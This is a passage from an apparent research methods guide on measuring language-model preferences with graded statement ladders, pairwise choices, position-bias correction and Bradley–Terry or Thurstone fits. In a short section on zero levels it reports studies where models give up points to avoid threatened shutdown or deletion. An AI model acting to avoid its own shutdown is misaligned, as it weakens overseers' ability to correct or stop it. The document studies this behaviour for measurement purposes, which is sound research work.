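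Intensity words sound more natural and suit properties that have no unit, but a model may not order them as the researcher does. Keeling and colleagues used eight, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain, because the words became hard to tell apart when they added more. One model, Command R+, gave up points more readily for "extremely mild" pleasure than for "mild" pleasure. It also avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the word "extremely" made mild levels look severe, so they dropped intensity words.

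*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten such words on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model read that architects should spend, for example, "slightly" more time on innovation, and then chose what percentage of their time should go to it. The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 per cent, while "moderately" led to 45, perhaps because it sounds like a call for restraint. The answers also depended on the starting point, and all ten words led to 80 per cent when the prompt put the current share at 75. Tabach chose the order of the words without checking it with people, so the model's order isn't necessarily wrong. But a ladder built from ten intensity words may have far fewer than ten distinct levels.

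The grading probably does register inside the model to some extent. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) could estimate the stated intensity of pain or pleasure from the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, whether the intensity was given in numbers or words. However, they fitted and scored their estimates on the same prompts, and information that can be read from a model's activations need not affect its choices.

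Quantities have real units, so their levels can be compared by size as well as by order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses counts, such as "60 giant pandas are saved from dying." Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (*Cash or Comfort?*, 2025) had models decide whether a user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or enduring pain. They could then express the results as prices. For an hour's wait before an appointment, GPT-4o required about €5.32 and Llama 3.3 about €0.96.

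Most of those models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the payment rose. But some tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. A ladder with those sums as tiers could produce a falling curve because of how a model reacts to round numbers.

How the researcher presents quantities can also affect their spacing. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When each prompt contained one amount, even small sums often got nearly the strongest possible rating, leaving little room for larger ones. When two of the models saw all the amounts together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. A ladder is closer to the first arrangement because it shows one tier at a time. Choices may differ from ratings, however, since most of the models tested chose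 between gambles and sure sums largely by expected value.

Quantities are the natural choice for measuring how much of one thing a model would trade for another, and numbers allow a quick first test. Descriptions are better for testing whether a model's values extend to new cases, because the model has to work out that reading a newspaper takes better sight than seeing furniture. They are also the hardest to write without changing something other than the level.

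### Why include a zero

When levels are numbers or quantities, it is easy to add one at which the property is absent. Mikaelson and colleagues included a zero level for every threat and reward. A model that gives up points to avoid a shutdown of zero length is reacting to the word "shutdown", since there is nothing to avoid.

A zero level can also separate a reaction to the presence of something from a reaction to its amount. Claude Opus 4.1 took the most points when the chance of deletion was 0 and gave them up at every level from 1 to 10. Without the zero, its answers would have been the same throughout, and nobody could have told whether the threat caused them. Keeling and colleagues ran a separate control that left out pain and pleasure, and all nine models took the most points in all 50 runs. This control shows the models understood the game, but it can't reveal a reaction to the word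 "pain".

Zero levels can also cause problems. The models that Cedro and colleagues tested sometimes turned down money for no inconvenience, even €1,000 to wait 0 minutes. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Treating zero as a separate control is therefore safer than making it the bottom tier.

A described ladder can also have one. In the running example, it would read, "An eye operation leaves a blind man able to see no better than before." If a model often picked this over the library, something other than the man's sight would be influencing the choice.

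### Auditing the eye-operation ladder

Most tiers of the eye-operation ladder are easy to order, because someone who can manage one tier can usually manage those below it. The order of T4 and T5 is doubtful, because some judges might value recognising a friend's face (T4) above reading a book in large print (T5). A judge that preferred T4 in both presentation orders, and made no other mistake, would get 40 of the 42 answers right, so the ladder would pass the pair audit with 95.2 per cent but fail the ranking audit.

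A judge in the property audit would flag the same step, because it moves from faces to books, which introduces the link with the library. Replacing T5 with another tier about faces would only move that change to the step from T5 to T6. It is better to keep T5 and add reference statements unrelated to reading.

T7, with its hint that the man is ill, is easier to repair:

- Old T7: "read the smallest print on a medicine label"
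- New T7: "read the smallest print in a newspaper"

T6 and T7 now both involve a newspaper and differ only in how small the print is that the man can read. The improvement may be too small for a model to detect, so the new tier needs checking. This means repeating 23 of the ladder's 103 audit queries, because T7 appears in six pairs, one step and the full ranking.

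## Asking the question and recording the answer

Once a ladder has passed its audits, the researcher chooses a prompt. Ajayi and colleagues used the same basic prompt as Mazeika and colleagues. It asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, lists the two statements as Option A and Option B, and tells the model to reply with only A or B.

### Wording and labels

Some rewordings of this question make little difference, while others change what it measures. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, four models ranked 200 films under four wordings. Each model gave similar rankings when asked which film it preferred, which it liked more or which was closer to its taste. The average rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.88, about as high as between repeated runs with a single wording. When the models were asked which film they would recommend to a general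 audience, the correlation with the other rankings dropped to about 0.3. Asking which outcome is better for the town would cause the same problem with the eye-operation ladder, because few townspeople benefit from one man's sight.

Mazeika and colleagues tried other phrasings, seven languages, typing errors and labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. But a correlation over such varied outcomes could stay high even if neighbouring tiers of a ladder swapped places. In the survey experiments in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversing the order of the answers, or having models reply with a number instead of the text of an answer, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries.

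Because the option labelled A always comes first, a model that favours the letter A gives the same answers as one that favours the first position. Showing each pair in both orders balances both effects, but a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to vary the letters separately from the positions.

### Neutral answers, refusals and reasoning

Letting the model answer "neither" would remove many of the choices that make up a curve. When the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

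The position of a neutral option can also affect whether the model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test that used questions about social bias, with the answer options in three different arrangements. The overall rate of abstaining barely changed, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8 per cent of the questions. It is therefore better to draw the curve from forced choices and offer a neutral option in a separate run, placing it first, second and third equally often.

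Even a forced choice produces some answers without a usable letter, because the model refuses or says that both outcomes are good. Ajayi and colleagues leave these answers out of the count. This does little harm if they are rare. But if a model refuses 14 of 20 questions about a tier and picks the tier in the other six, the tier's win rate is 1, the same as if the model had picked it all 20 times.

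Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many answers they dropped. The number could matter for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning switched on, whose replies they capped at 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. A reply that reaches the cap before its final line contains no answer. Counts of unreadable answers for each tier and order would show whether this was a problem.

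For the reasoning runs, Ajayi and colleagues told the model to think the question through and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". They also switched on the model's own reasoning setting where it had one. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but because the prompt and the setting changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Running the reasoning prompt with the setting off would help separate their effects.

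Reasoning can also change which option a model favours. In one experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation*, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for their reasons first significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Answers with and without reasoning should therefore go into separate curves.

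### Balancing the order

Position bias can be very large. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. Across the 27 runs with position records, the rate at which a model picked the first-listed description ranged from 11 to 92 per cent. In the median run, the model picked the same position both times for 40 per cent of the items.

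Those runs used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of the 15 models chose the first option between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. The other three chose the second option 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time.

But an even split doesn't rule out position bias, because some pairs may favour the first position and others the second. On the second of two sets of political questions in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV had an average bias of only 0.3 percentage points, yet reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.5 per cent of pairs. Position bias matters for preference curves because it is concentrated where two options are close in value, according to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), and that is where a curve climbs from 0 to 1.

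Ajayi and colleagues ask each question ten times with the tier first and ten times with it second. If the model picks the tier *f* times in the first arrangement and *s* times in the second, and *n*_f and *n*_s are the numbers of readable answers, then

win rate = (*f* + *s*) / (*n*_f + *n*_s)

If the tier comes first in ten of twenty readable answers and second in the other ten, a model that always picks the first option chooses the tier in 10/20, or 0.5. This rate becomes skewed if one order produces more unreadable answers. If only five answers are readable when the tier comes second, the same model's rate is 10/15, or 0.67. Averaging the separate rates for the two orders, *f*/*n*_f and *s*/*n*_s, still gives 0.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses this average in one of its checks.

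Balancing the order has a hidden cost, which is that a win rate of 0.5 can come from position alone. Suppose a model produces these results on the eye-operation ladder:

| Tier | Win rate, tier first | Win rate, tier second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within each order, the model always makes the same choice at a given tier. It picks whichever statement comes first at T3, T4 and T5, and the same statement in both orders at every other tier. Putting the man first lowers the tier at which he beats the library from T6 to T3. Combining the two orders makes the curve look graded, as if the model were undecided between the library and the middle tiers. If it were, both columns would show rates near 0.5 at those tiers.

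Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over a car in both orders, but always answered "A" when the sum was $3,000. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. In support, they show that averaging the two orders makes fitted utilities better at predicting a model's other choices. This supports scoring such pairs as ties, but it doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent. A preference gap would produce the same answers, and so would a weak preference outweighed by position bias.

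Combining results from the two presentation orders can also hide a fall in the curve. If a model picks whatever comes first at T4 and whatever comes second at T5, both tiers score 0.5 and the combined curve looks flat, but the curve for trials with the tier first drops from 1 to 0. Researchers should publish a separate curve for each order, which requires no extra model calls. For runs without reasoning, the records that Ajayi and colleagues describe contain only the combined counts.

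### Repeating the question

Tests confirm that a model asked the same question again at temperature 0 almost always gives the same answer. The film study asked eight models about the same pairs ten times each, and on average 96 to 100 per cent of a model's answers to a pair matched its most common one. Three models never changed their answer to a pair in 400 calls. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 requests exactly and got the same winner in 98.6 per cent of them.

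The twenty trials behind each win rate in the ladder experiment therefore amount to little more than two pieces of evidence, one from each order. Treating them as independent makes the win rate look far more certain than it is. If a model picks an option ten times out of ten in one order and never in the other, the 50% win rate combines two firm but conflicting answers, unlike ten heads in twenty coin tosses, where each toss is separate evidence about the coin.

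The temperature setting doesn't always take effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support it. A direct request that sets a temperature returns an error, while the same request through OpenRouter, a service that passes calls on to many providers, succeeds but the setting has no effect. Ajayi and colleagues called GPT-5.4 directly through OpenAI with reasoning on and list a temperature of 0, so it is unclear what temperature those runs used.

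One alternative is to sample the answer repeatedly at temperature 1 and record the win rate. With twenty draws, the win rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20), or about 0.11 when *p*, the model's probability of picking the tier, is 0.5. Halving that error takes eighty draws. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the temperature hardly affected their average utilities, with correlations above 0.99, and that the number of samples mattered more for GPT-4o.

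Reading the probabilities of the two letters directly avoids this sampling error, and one call in each order may be enough. It can also separate the middle tiers in the table above. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the letter that stands for the tier:

| Tier | Tier first | Tier second | Plain average | Average through log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
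| T5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

At temperature 0, T3 and T5 each beat the library in every trial where they are listed first and lose to it whenever they are listed second, so both score 0.5. The probabilities show that the model leans towards the library over T3 and towards T5 over the library.

If coming first adds a fixed amount *b* to an option's log-odds, the last column removes the effect of position. When the preference between the statements contributes *d*, the tier's log-odds are *d* + *b* in one order and *d* − *b* in the other, and their average is *d*. The plain average of the two probabilities is too close to 0.5. Żatuchin describes the same compression and recommends recording the position on every trial so that researchers can model its effect.

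Not every provider reveals these probabilities, and they are less useful when a model reasons first, because the final letter then depends on the particular reasoning it wrote. They also vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the system processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so averaging several calls is worthwhile in that range.

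Ajayi and colleagues used probabilities for only one model, GLM-4.5 Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. If they recorded the probabilities rather than just the more likely letter, the strict test was harder for this model's curves to pass than for the others, because the test allows ties, such as two win rates of 0, and two probabilities are almost never equal.

A third approach is to vary the prompt to test whether a preference stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young use four wordings for each task. These combine two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role for the model to play, such as a professional comedian for jokes. They show each pair in both orders under each wording, label the options with random letters instead of A and B, and sample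 several answers at the model's default temperature. They then repeat their test of strong stochastic transitivity within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Violations remain in all eight, so mixing wordings or orders cannot be their only cause.

A ladder would need new letters drawn for each trial. The published procedure draws them once per pair, so a model biased towards the letter Q could favour one option in every trial of that pair. It would also be safer to use four close paraphrases without a role. In the cover-letter experiment, switching the role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six dimensions.

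### Choosing the reference statements

A reference statement is useful only if some tiers beat it and others don't. The next table extends the invented eye-operation example, using the earlier Bradley–Terry scores. The library scores 0, and the other three reference statements score −6, 2.2 and 6.

| Tier | A town repaints a park bench (−6) | The library (0) | A city opens a children's hospital (2.2) | A vaccine ends malaria (6) |
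|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| T2 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| T3 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| T4 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| T5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| T6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| T7 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The bench and the vaccine produce saturated curves. The differences in how the model values the seven tiers haven't changed, but twenty trials would hardly show them. The hospital is a more valuable comparison item, so it separates the top tiers better. Going from T6 to T7 adds 18 percentage points against the hospital and only 5 against the library.

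*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies a similar problem in rankings of language models, where a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed rival. A good choice of rival reduced the noise by up to 0.19 correlation points, but even the best one left 39 per cent of the test items tied. The paper recommends avoiding a fixed rival where possible. A ladder needs one, because comparing the tiers only with one another would not show how their value relates to anything else. The paper also recommends trying the candidates on a small sample first and reporting how informative the chosen one was, which applies to ladders too.

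The spread of the reference statements matters more than their number. A decisive model switches from choosing the reference to choosing the ladder's statement at one point on the ladder, so each reference mainly tests the steps near its own value. Thirty references spread evenly over a six-step ladder would give five per step, enough to notice when one reference has a special link with a step, as the library has with reading. But Ajayi and colleagues used the same thirty for all 100 ladders, so some references will be too strong or too weak for some ladders.

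A pilot can find references that are too weak or too strong. Comparing thirty candidates with only T1 and T7, in both orders, takes 120 calls. If T1 wins in both orders, the candidate is probably too weak, and if T7 loses in both, the candidate is probably too strong. A curve that stays at exactly 0 or 1 never falls, so it passes the strict test automatically. Dropping references that produce such curves can therefore lower a model's score without any change in its behaviour. Researchers who compare models should use the same references for all of them and report how many curves stayed at 0 or 1 for each model.

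### Cost and where to save

Seven tiers, thirty references and twenty trials come to 4,200 calls per ladder, or about 420,000 per model for 100 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues paid between $0.96 and $924.23 per model:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.96 | |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | $4.79 | $18.08 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | $9.97 | $344.64 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | $18.83 | $150.41 |
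| GPT-5.4 | $61.70 | $592.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $135.53 | $924.23 |

The reasoning runs of Opus and GPT-5.4 alone account for more than half of the experiment's total cost.

The easiest way to save money is to stop repeating identical calls. One call in each order at temperature 0 would take 420 calls per ladder, a tenth of the original number, and would cut the most expensive run to about $92. Some of the savings could be spent on better evidence, by asking each comparison in four wordings and both orders, with new letters each time. That takes eight calls per comparison, or 1,680 per ladder. Reasoning models also need some repeated calls, because their written reasoning can differ from one call to the next.

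Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to choose them as the results come in. Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and on outcomes they had compared less often, which predicted preferences better than the same number of random pairs. On a ladder, one could first compare T1, T4 and T7 with a reference, then test only the tiers between the last loss and the first win.

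Skipping tiers works well for finding where a curve crosses one half, but it assumes that the skipped tiers follow the expected order, which is what the strict test is supposed to check. If T4 and T7 both beat the library, the procedure would never reveal that T5 loses to it. A study of coherence should therefore keep all seven tiers and reduce the number of comparisons by using fewer repeats and fewer saturated references.

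## Turning choices into a preference curve

The simplest summary of a model's answers is the win rate for each tier against each reference statement. If T4 of the eye-operation ladder wins 11 of 20 comparisons against the library, for example, its win rate is 0.55. The next table gives invented counts for the whole ladder against the library and the children's hospital.

| Tier | Picks over the library (of 20) | Picks over the hospital (of 20) | Average of the two win rates |
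|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| T2 | 2 | 0 | 0.050 |
| T3 | 6 | 1 | 0.175 |
| T4 | 11 | 2 | 0.325 |
| T5 | 15 | 5 | 0.500 |
| T6 | 18 | 10 | 0.700 |
| T7 | 19 | 14 | 0.825 |

### What averaging hides

The last column is the averaged curve, the mean of a ladder's preference curves over all its reference statements. It smooths out noise and gives one line per ladder, but it doesn't describe any choice the model made. Here it reaches one half at T5, yet the model picks T5 over the library three times in four and picks the hospital over T5 just as often. With a different pair of reference statements, the averaged curve would cross one half at a different tier.

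Averaging also makes a model look less decisive than it is. If a model's choice flips at a single tier for each reference statement, but that tier is T2 for one statement and T3 for another, each curve jumps straight from 0 to 1. Their average climbs in small steps, as if the model's choices for each statement were inconsistent.

A flat average is just as hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues plotted averaged curves for each model, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, although the model picked the higher tier in more than 98 per cent of direct comparisons. One possible reason is saturation. If half the reference statements always win and the other half always lose, the average stays at 0.5 on every tier.

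Most importantly for tests of coherence, an average can rise while one of its curves falls:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one reference | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Against another | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With more reference statements, averaging can hide a larger drop in a single curve. With thirty, one curve can drop by 0.29 at some step and the average will still rise if the other 29 curves each gain just over 0.01. This is why the strict test requires checking every curve separately.

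### The logistic fit

A regression can combine the reference statements without blurring them together. Ajayi and colleagues fit this equation to each ladder:

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = α + β(*t* − 4) + γ_c

*P* is the chance that the model picks tier *t* over reference statement *c*, so the left side is the log-odds of a win. Each step up the ladder adds the slope β to the log-odds. Each reference statement has its own term γ_c, which is higher if the statement is easier to beat. Subtracting 4 from the tier number makes α + γ_c the log-odds at T4, the original statement.

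Fitting the equation to the counts above by maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the observed picks most probable) gives a slope of 1.04. Each step up a tier therefore multiplies the odds of a win by *e*^1.04, or about 2.8. Near an even split, where the curve is steepest, each step raises the probability of a win by about 25 percentage points. At T4, the log-odds of a win are 0.11 against the library and −2.17 against the hospital.

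The model is evenly split where the log-odds are zero, which happens at

*t*\* = 4 − (α + γ_c) / β

This is about 3.9 for the library (4 − 0.11/1.04) and about 6.1 for the hospital (4 + 2.17/1.04). Fitting one line to all the counts, without the separate terms, would lower the slope to 0.84 because the gap between the two reference statements would look like indecision.

The straight line makes every step equally long in log-odds and gives the ladder the same slope against every reference statement. Suppose another ladder has win rates of 0.10 at T1, T2 and T3 and 0.90 from T4 upwards. Its fitted slope is 1.09, close to that of the eye-operation ladder, although the two curves have very different shapes. The line predicts 0.35 at T3, about 25 points too high, and 0.61 at T4, about 29 points too low.

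A fitted line with a positive slope also never falls, even where the data drop from one tier to the next. It can therefore measure a trend but can't test whether the model keeps the tiers in order. Isotonic regression has the same limitation because it fits the closest curve that never falls, but it doesn't assume equal steps between tiers.

Even-split points also need careful interpretation. No statement exists at tier 3.9, so the value only means that the switch happens just below T4. For the vaccine that ends malaria, which scored 6 in the earlier table, the same slope would put the even split near tier 10. The ladder has only seven tiers, so that estimate is a guess about statements nobody has written.

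If a model is so decisive that its curve runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, a steeper line always fits better, so the best slope is infinite. Ajayi and colleagues keep the slope finite by penalizing large coefficients in the fit that pools a ladder's reference statements. But a decisive model's slope then depends partly on the size of the penalty, so it is better to report the two tiers between which the model's choice flips.

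### The Bradley–Terry model

If each tier has its own score in place of β(*t* − 4), the steps can differ in length. The result is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every statement *i* has a score *s*_i and

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_i − *s*_j))

Two options with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a probability of 0.73, and one that leads by 2 has a probability of 0.88. Researchers normally fit the scores by maximum likelihood. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the same method for placing texts on a scale, such as how negative a political advertisement is.

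At the best fit, each statement's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A small example shows what this does. Suppose that, besides the comparisons with the library, the model compares T5 directly with T4 and picks T5 in 19 of 20 trials. Two models fitted to these three pairs give the following win rates:

| Pair | Picks out of 20 | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
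| T4 over the library | 11 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| T5 over the library | 15 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| T5 over T4 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

T5 won 34 of its 40 trials, the library won 14 of 40, and T4 won 12 of 40. With the library's score fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.66 for T5 and −0.16 for T4. T4 scores below the library, despite beating it 11 to 9, because T4 lost to T5 more often than the library did.

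The trouble comes from the statistical model's assumption that all statements are equally noisy. One way to derive the model is to give each statement a fixed value plus a random error, drawn independently from the same slightly skewed distribution (the Gumbel distribution). From the comparisons with the library alone, the model would predict that T5 beats T4 only 71 per cent of the time. Real ladders fit this assumption poorly in the same way, because language models order the tiers almost perfectly in direct comparisons, but their choices against outside statements are often much less orderly.

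### The Thurstone model

Thurstone's model lets both the mean μ and the spread σ differ between statements, and Mazeika and colleagues fit both for every outcome. The model fits the example above exactly if the library has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while T4 and T5 have means of 0.13 and 0.69 and spreads of 0.24. On this account, the value the language model assigns to the library varies a lot between comparisons, while the value it assigns to the man's sight hardly varies. T5 then beats T4 reliably, but either may lose to the library when the library's value happens to be high.

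The exact fit is no evidence for this account, because it used three free numbers (two means and the tiers' common spread) to match three win rates. A correlation between the tiers' values could also explain the results. The full version of Thurstone's law divides the gap between the means by √(σ_x² + σ_y² − 2*r*σ_xσ_y), where *r* is the correlation between the two values. T4 and T5 describe the same man after the same operation, so their values may rise and fall together, which would make the choice between them more predictable. Mazeika and colleagues assume that *r* is zero, which is more reasonable for unrelated items such as a kayak and an asteroid than for two tiers of one ladder.

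Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry both assume that a statement's value follows the same distribution in every comparison. A language model violates this assumption if its view of T5 changes when T5 is paired with a library, and may also violate it if it switches between several orderings.

### Several ladders on one scale

Suppose a second ladder describes a village well, and its second tier beats the library 90 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that tier scores 2.20 relative to the library. T5 of the eye-operation ladder, which beats the library 75 per cent of the time, scores 1.10. The well tier's score is 1.10 higher, so it should beat T5 in about 75 per cent of trials, although nobody has yet compared the two. Comparing them directly would test the common scale with few extra trials.

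A joint fit does the same for all statements at once. The ladders must be linked through shared reference statements, because otherwise one could raise every score in one group by the same amount without changing any prediction. Statements that win or lose every trial need a penalty or more suitable rivals, since their best-fitting scores are infinite.

With 100 ladders and 30 reference statements, a joint Bradley–Terry fit would estimate 729 free scores from 21,000 comparisons, giving each reference statement one score across all ladders. Ajayi and colleagues instead fit each ladder separately, so a reference statement can score high in one ladder's fit and low in another's. This is safer for studying one ladder, but slopes and reference terms from different ladders aren't on a common scale.

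When every tier is compared with the same reference statements equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the tiers in the same order as the averaged curve, because a tier with more wins gets a higher score. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that Liusie, Raina, Fathullah and Gales (2024) found something similar with language models as judges. Simple win ratios did almost as well as Bradley–Terry when the judges had compared all pairs, but Bradley–Terry had a small, consistent advantage when they had compared only some. Win ratios are unfair when some pairs are missing because one statement may have faced stronger competitors than another.

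### How Mazeika and colleagues choose the next pair

The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues compare 2*N* log₂ *N* pairs, where *N* is the number of outcomes. That is about 9,000 pairs, or 7 per cent of the total. With twenty answers per pair, ten for each order of the two outcomes, this makes about 179,000 questions.

They choose the pairs in rounds:

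1. Compare a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the Thurstone model.
2. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those whose estimated means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. Draw a batch at random from these pairs, loosening the two limits or adding random pairs if there are too few.
4. Put the batch to the language model, refit and return to step 2.

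Close pairs are more informative because their answers are harder to predict. In a logistic model, the information one independent answer gives about the difference in scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one option wins. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95, so an answer on the even pair gives about five times as much information.

An optional last step takes the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs that the language model never saw, treats them as answers, and fits again. This may steady the estimates, but it adds no evidence about the language model. Tests of coherence should therefore score the fit only on the language model's real answers to pairs held out from fitting. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preference on held-out pairs 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered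 at random.

The procedure suits a large pool of unrelated outcomes. It is less good at detecting a drop in a particular curve, because it may never compare the tiers on either side of the drop with the same reference statement. Sparse comparisons can even put two neighbouring quantities in the wrong order by chance, when asking about the pair directly would have shown the right order.

### Curves over quantities and exchange rates

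When levels are quantities, the horizontal axis has real units and the curve can yield a price. Mazeika and colleagues first estimate a utility for each amount of each good, such as a number of lives saved in one country. They then fit a curve to each good *X*:

*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X

The logarithm means that every doubling adds the same utility, *a*_X ln 2. Going from 10 to 20 lives counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. To find how much of *X* matches *N*_Y units of *Y*, one sets the two utilities equal and solves:

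*N*_X = exp( (*a*_Y ln *N*_Y + *b*_Y − *b*_X) / *a*_X )

They read from such curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

An invented example shows how fragile these rates can be. Eye operations and reopened libraries both have a slope of 0.40, but *b* is 0.92 higher for libraries. One library is then worth exp(0.92/0.40), or about 10 operations. A hundred libraries are worth about 1,000 operations, so the rate stays at about ten to one.

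If the true slope for operations is 0.35, one library is worth about 14 operations, and a hundred libraries are worth about 2,700, or 27 each. The rate then depends on the quantity, so quoting a single rate makes sense only if the slopes are equal or the quantity is stated.

The errors grow because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. If the slope is underestimated by 10 per cent and the difference in utility is held fixed, the estimated rate at one unit is the true rate raised to the power of 1/0.9. A true rate of 10 becomes 13, and a true rate of 1,000 becomes about 2,150. The same small error therefore inflates larger, more striking rates by a greater proportion.

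Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves usually fit very well, and they drop any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. That limit allows a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale where utilities run from roughly −3 to 3. With a slope of 0.40, an error that large changes the matching quantity by a factor of 1.75. The fitted line averages over several amounts, so its error should be smaller than that of any one point, but a good fit in utility doesn't guarantee a precise rate. Rates should be reported with an interval, calculated by resampling the pairs and repeating both fits.

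A more direct method is to vary one quantity against a fixed alternative and find the even split, where the model chooses each option half the time. Mazeika and colleagues do this for delayed money, using a logistic fit to find the later sum that the model values as much as $1,000 now. If that were $2,000 in a year, money a year away would count for half as much as money now. To estimate how many operations the model values as much as one library, one could likewise compare a library with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more operations. The estimate comes from choices near the even split and doesn't depend on a utility curve over the whole range.

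### The missing zero

None of these scales has a natural zero. Adding 100 to every Bradley–Terry score or every Thurstone mean leaves all the differences, and therefore all the predicted choices, unchanged. (In Thurstone's model, doubling every mean and spread also leaves the predicted choices unchanged.) In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, receiving $5,000 has a utility of −0.49. The negative sign means only that the outcome lies below the scale's arbitrary zero, not that the model would rather not have the money.

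More forced choices between outcomes won't locate the zero point that separates good outcomes from bad ones, because a model gives the same kind of answer whether it must pick between two bad outcomes or two good ones. Finding that point requires comparing outcomes with nothing happening, or some other kind of evidence.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind *Utility Engineering*, tries to set a zero point between good and bad experiences for a model. It studies "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some things were good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. Its measures include models' choices about which of two experiences felt better and their reports about themselves, according to the center's *CAIS Research Roundup*. The study checks the zero point against behaviour, including whether models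 use a stop button, and finds that models try to end bad experiences when they can.

Unlike a forced choice, a stop button lets the model choose between continuing an experience and ending it. But a model might also press the button because it was trained to leave abusive conversations, in which case the press would be weak evidence that the conversation was bad for it.

The position of the zero matters most for experiences near it. The Center for AI Safety gives scores for 18 kinds of interaction, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for a user's attempt to break the model's safeguards. Legal work scores +0.13 and nonsensical input −0.04. Moving the zero down by 0.4 would turn five of the ten negative kinds positive, including tedious tasks, without changing the ranking. An index that measures the share of experiences that are not negative therefore depends on where the zero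 is. The Center's index reduces this problem by counting only confidently negative experiences against a model.

Research on people suggests that different questions can give very different zeros. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists two results from a British pilot survey that used a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. On average, people put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26 and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. A model's use of a stop button and its reports about itself could also give different zeros, so the zero is worth estimating from each separately.

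For a ladder about the outside world, the obvious candidate for a zero point is a statement in which nothing changes, such as the eye operation that leaves the man's sight as it was. Tiers that score above it are the ones the model prefers to the present state of affairs. This zero applies only to that ladder, and it still needs checking against other wordings of "no change".

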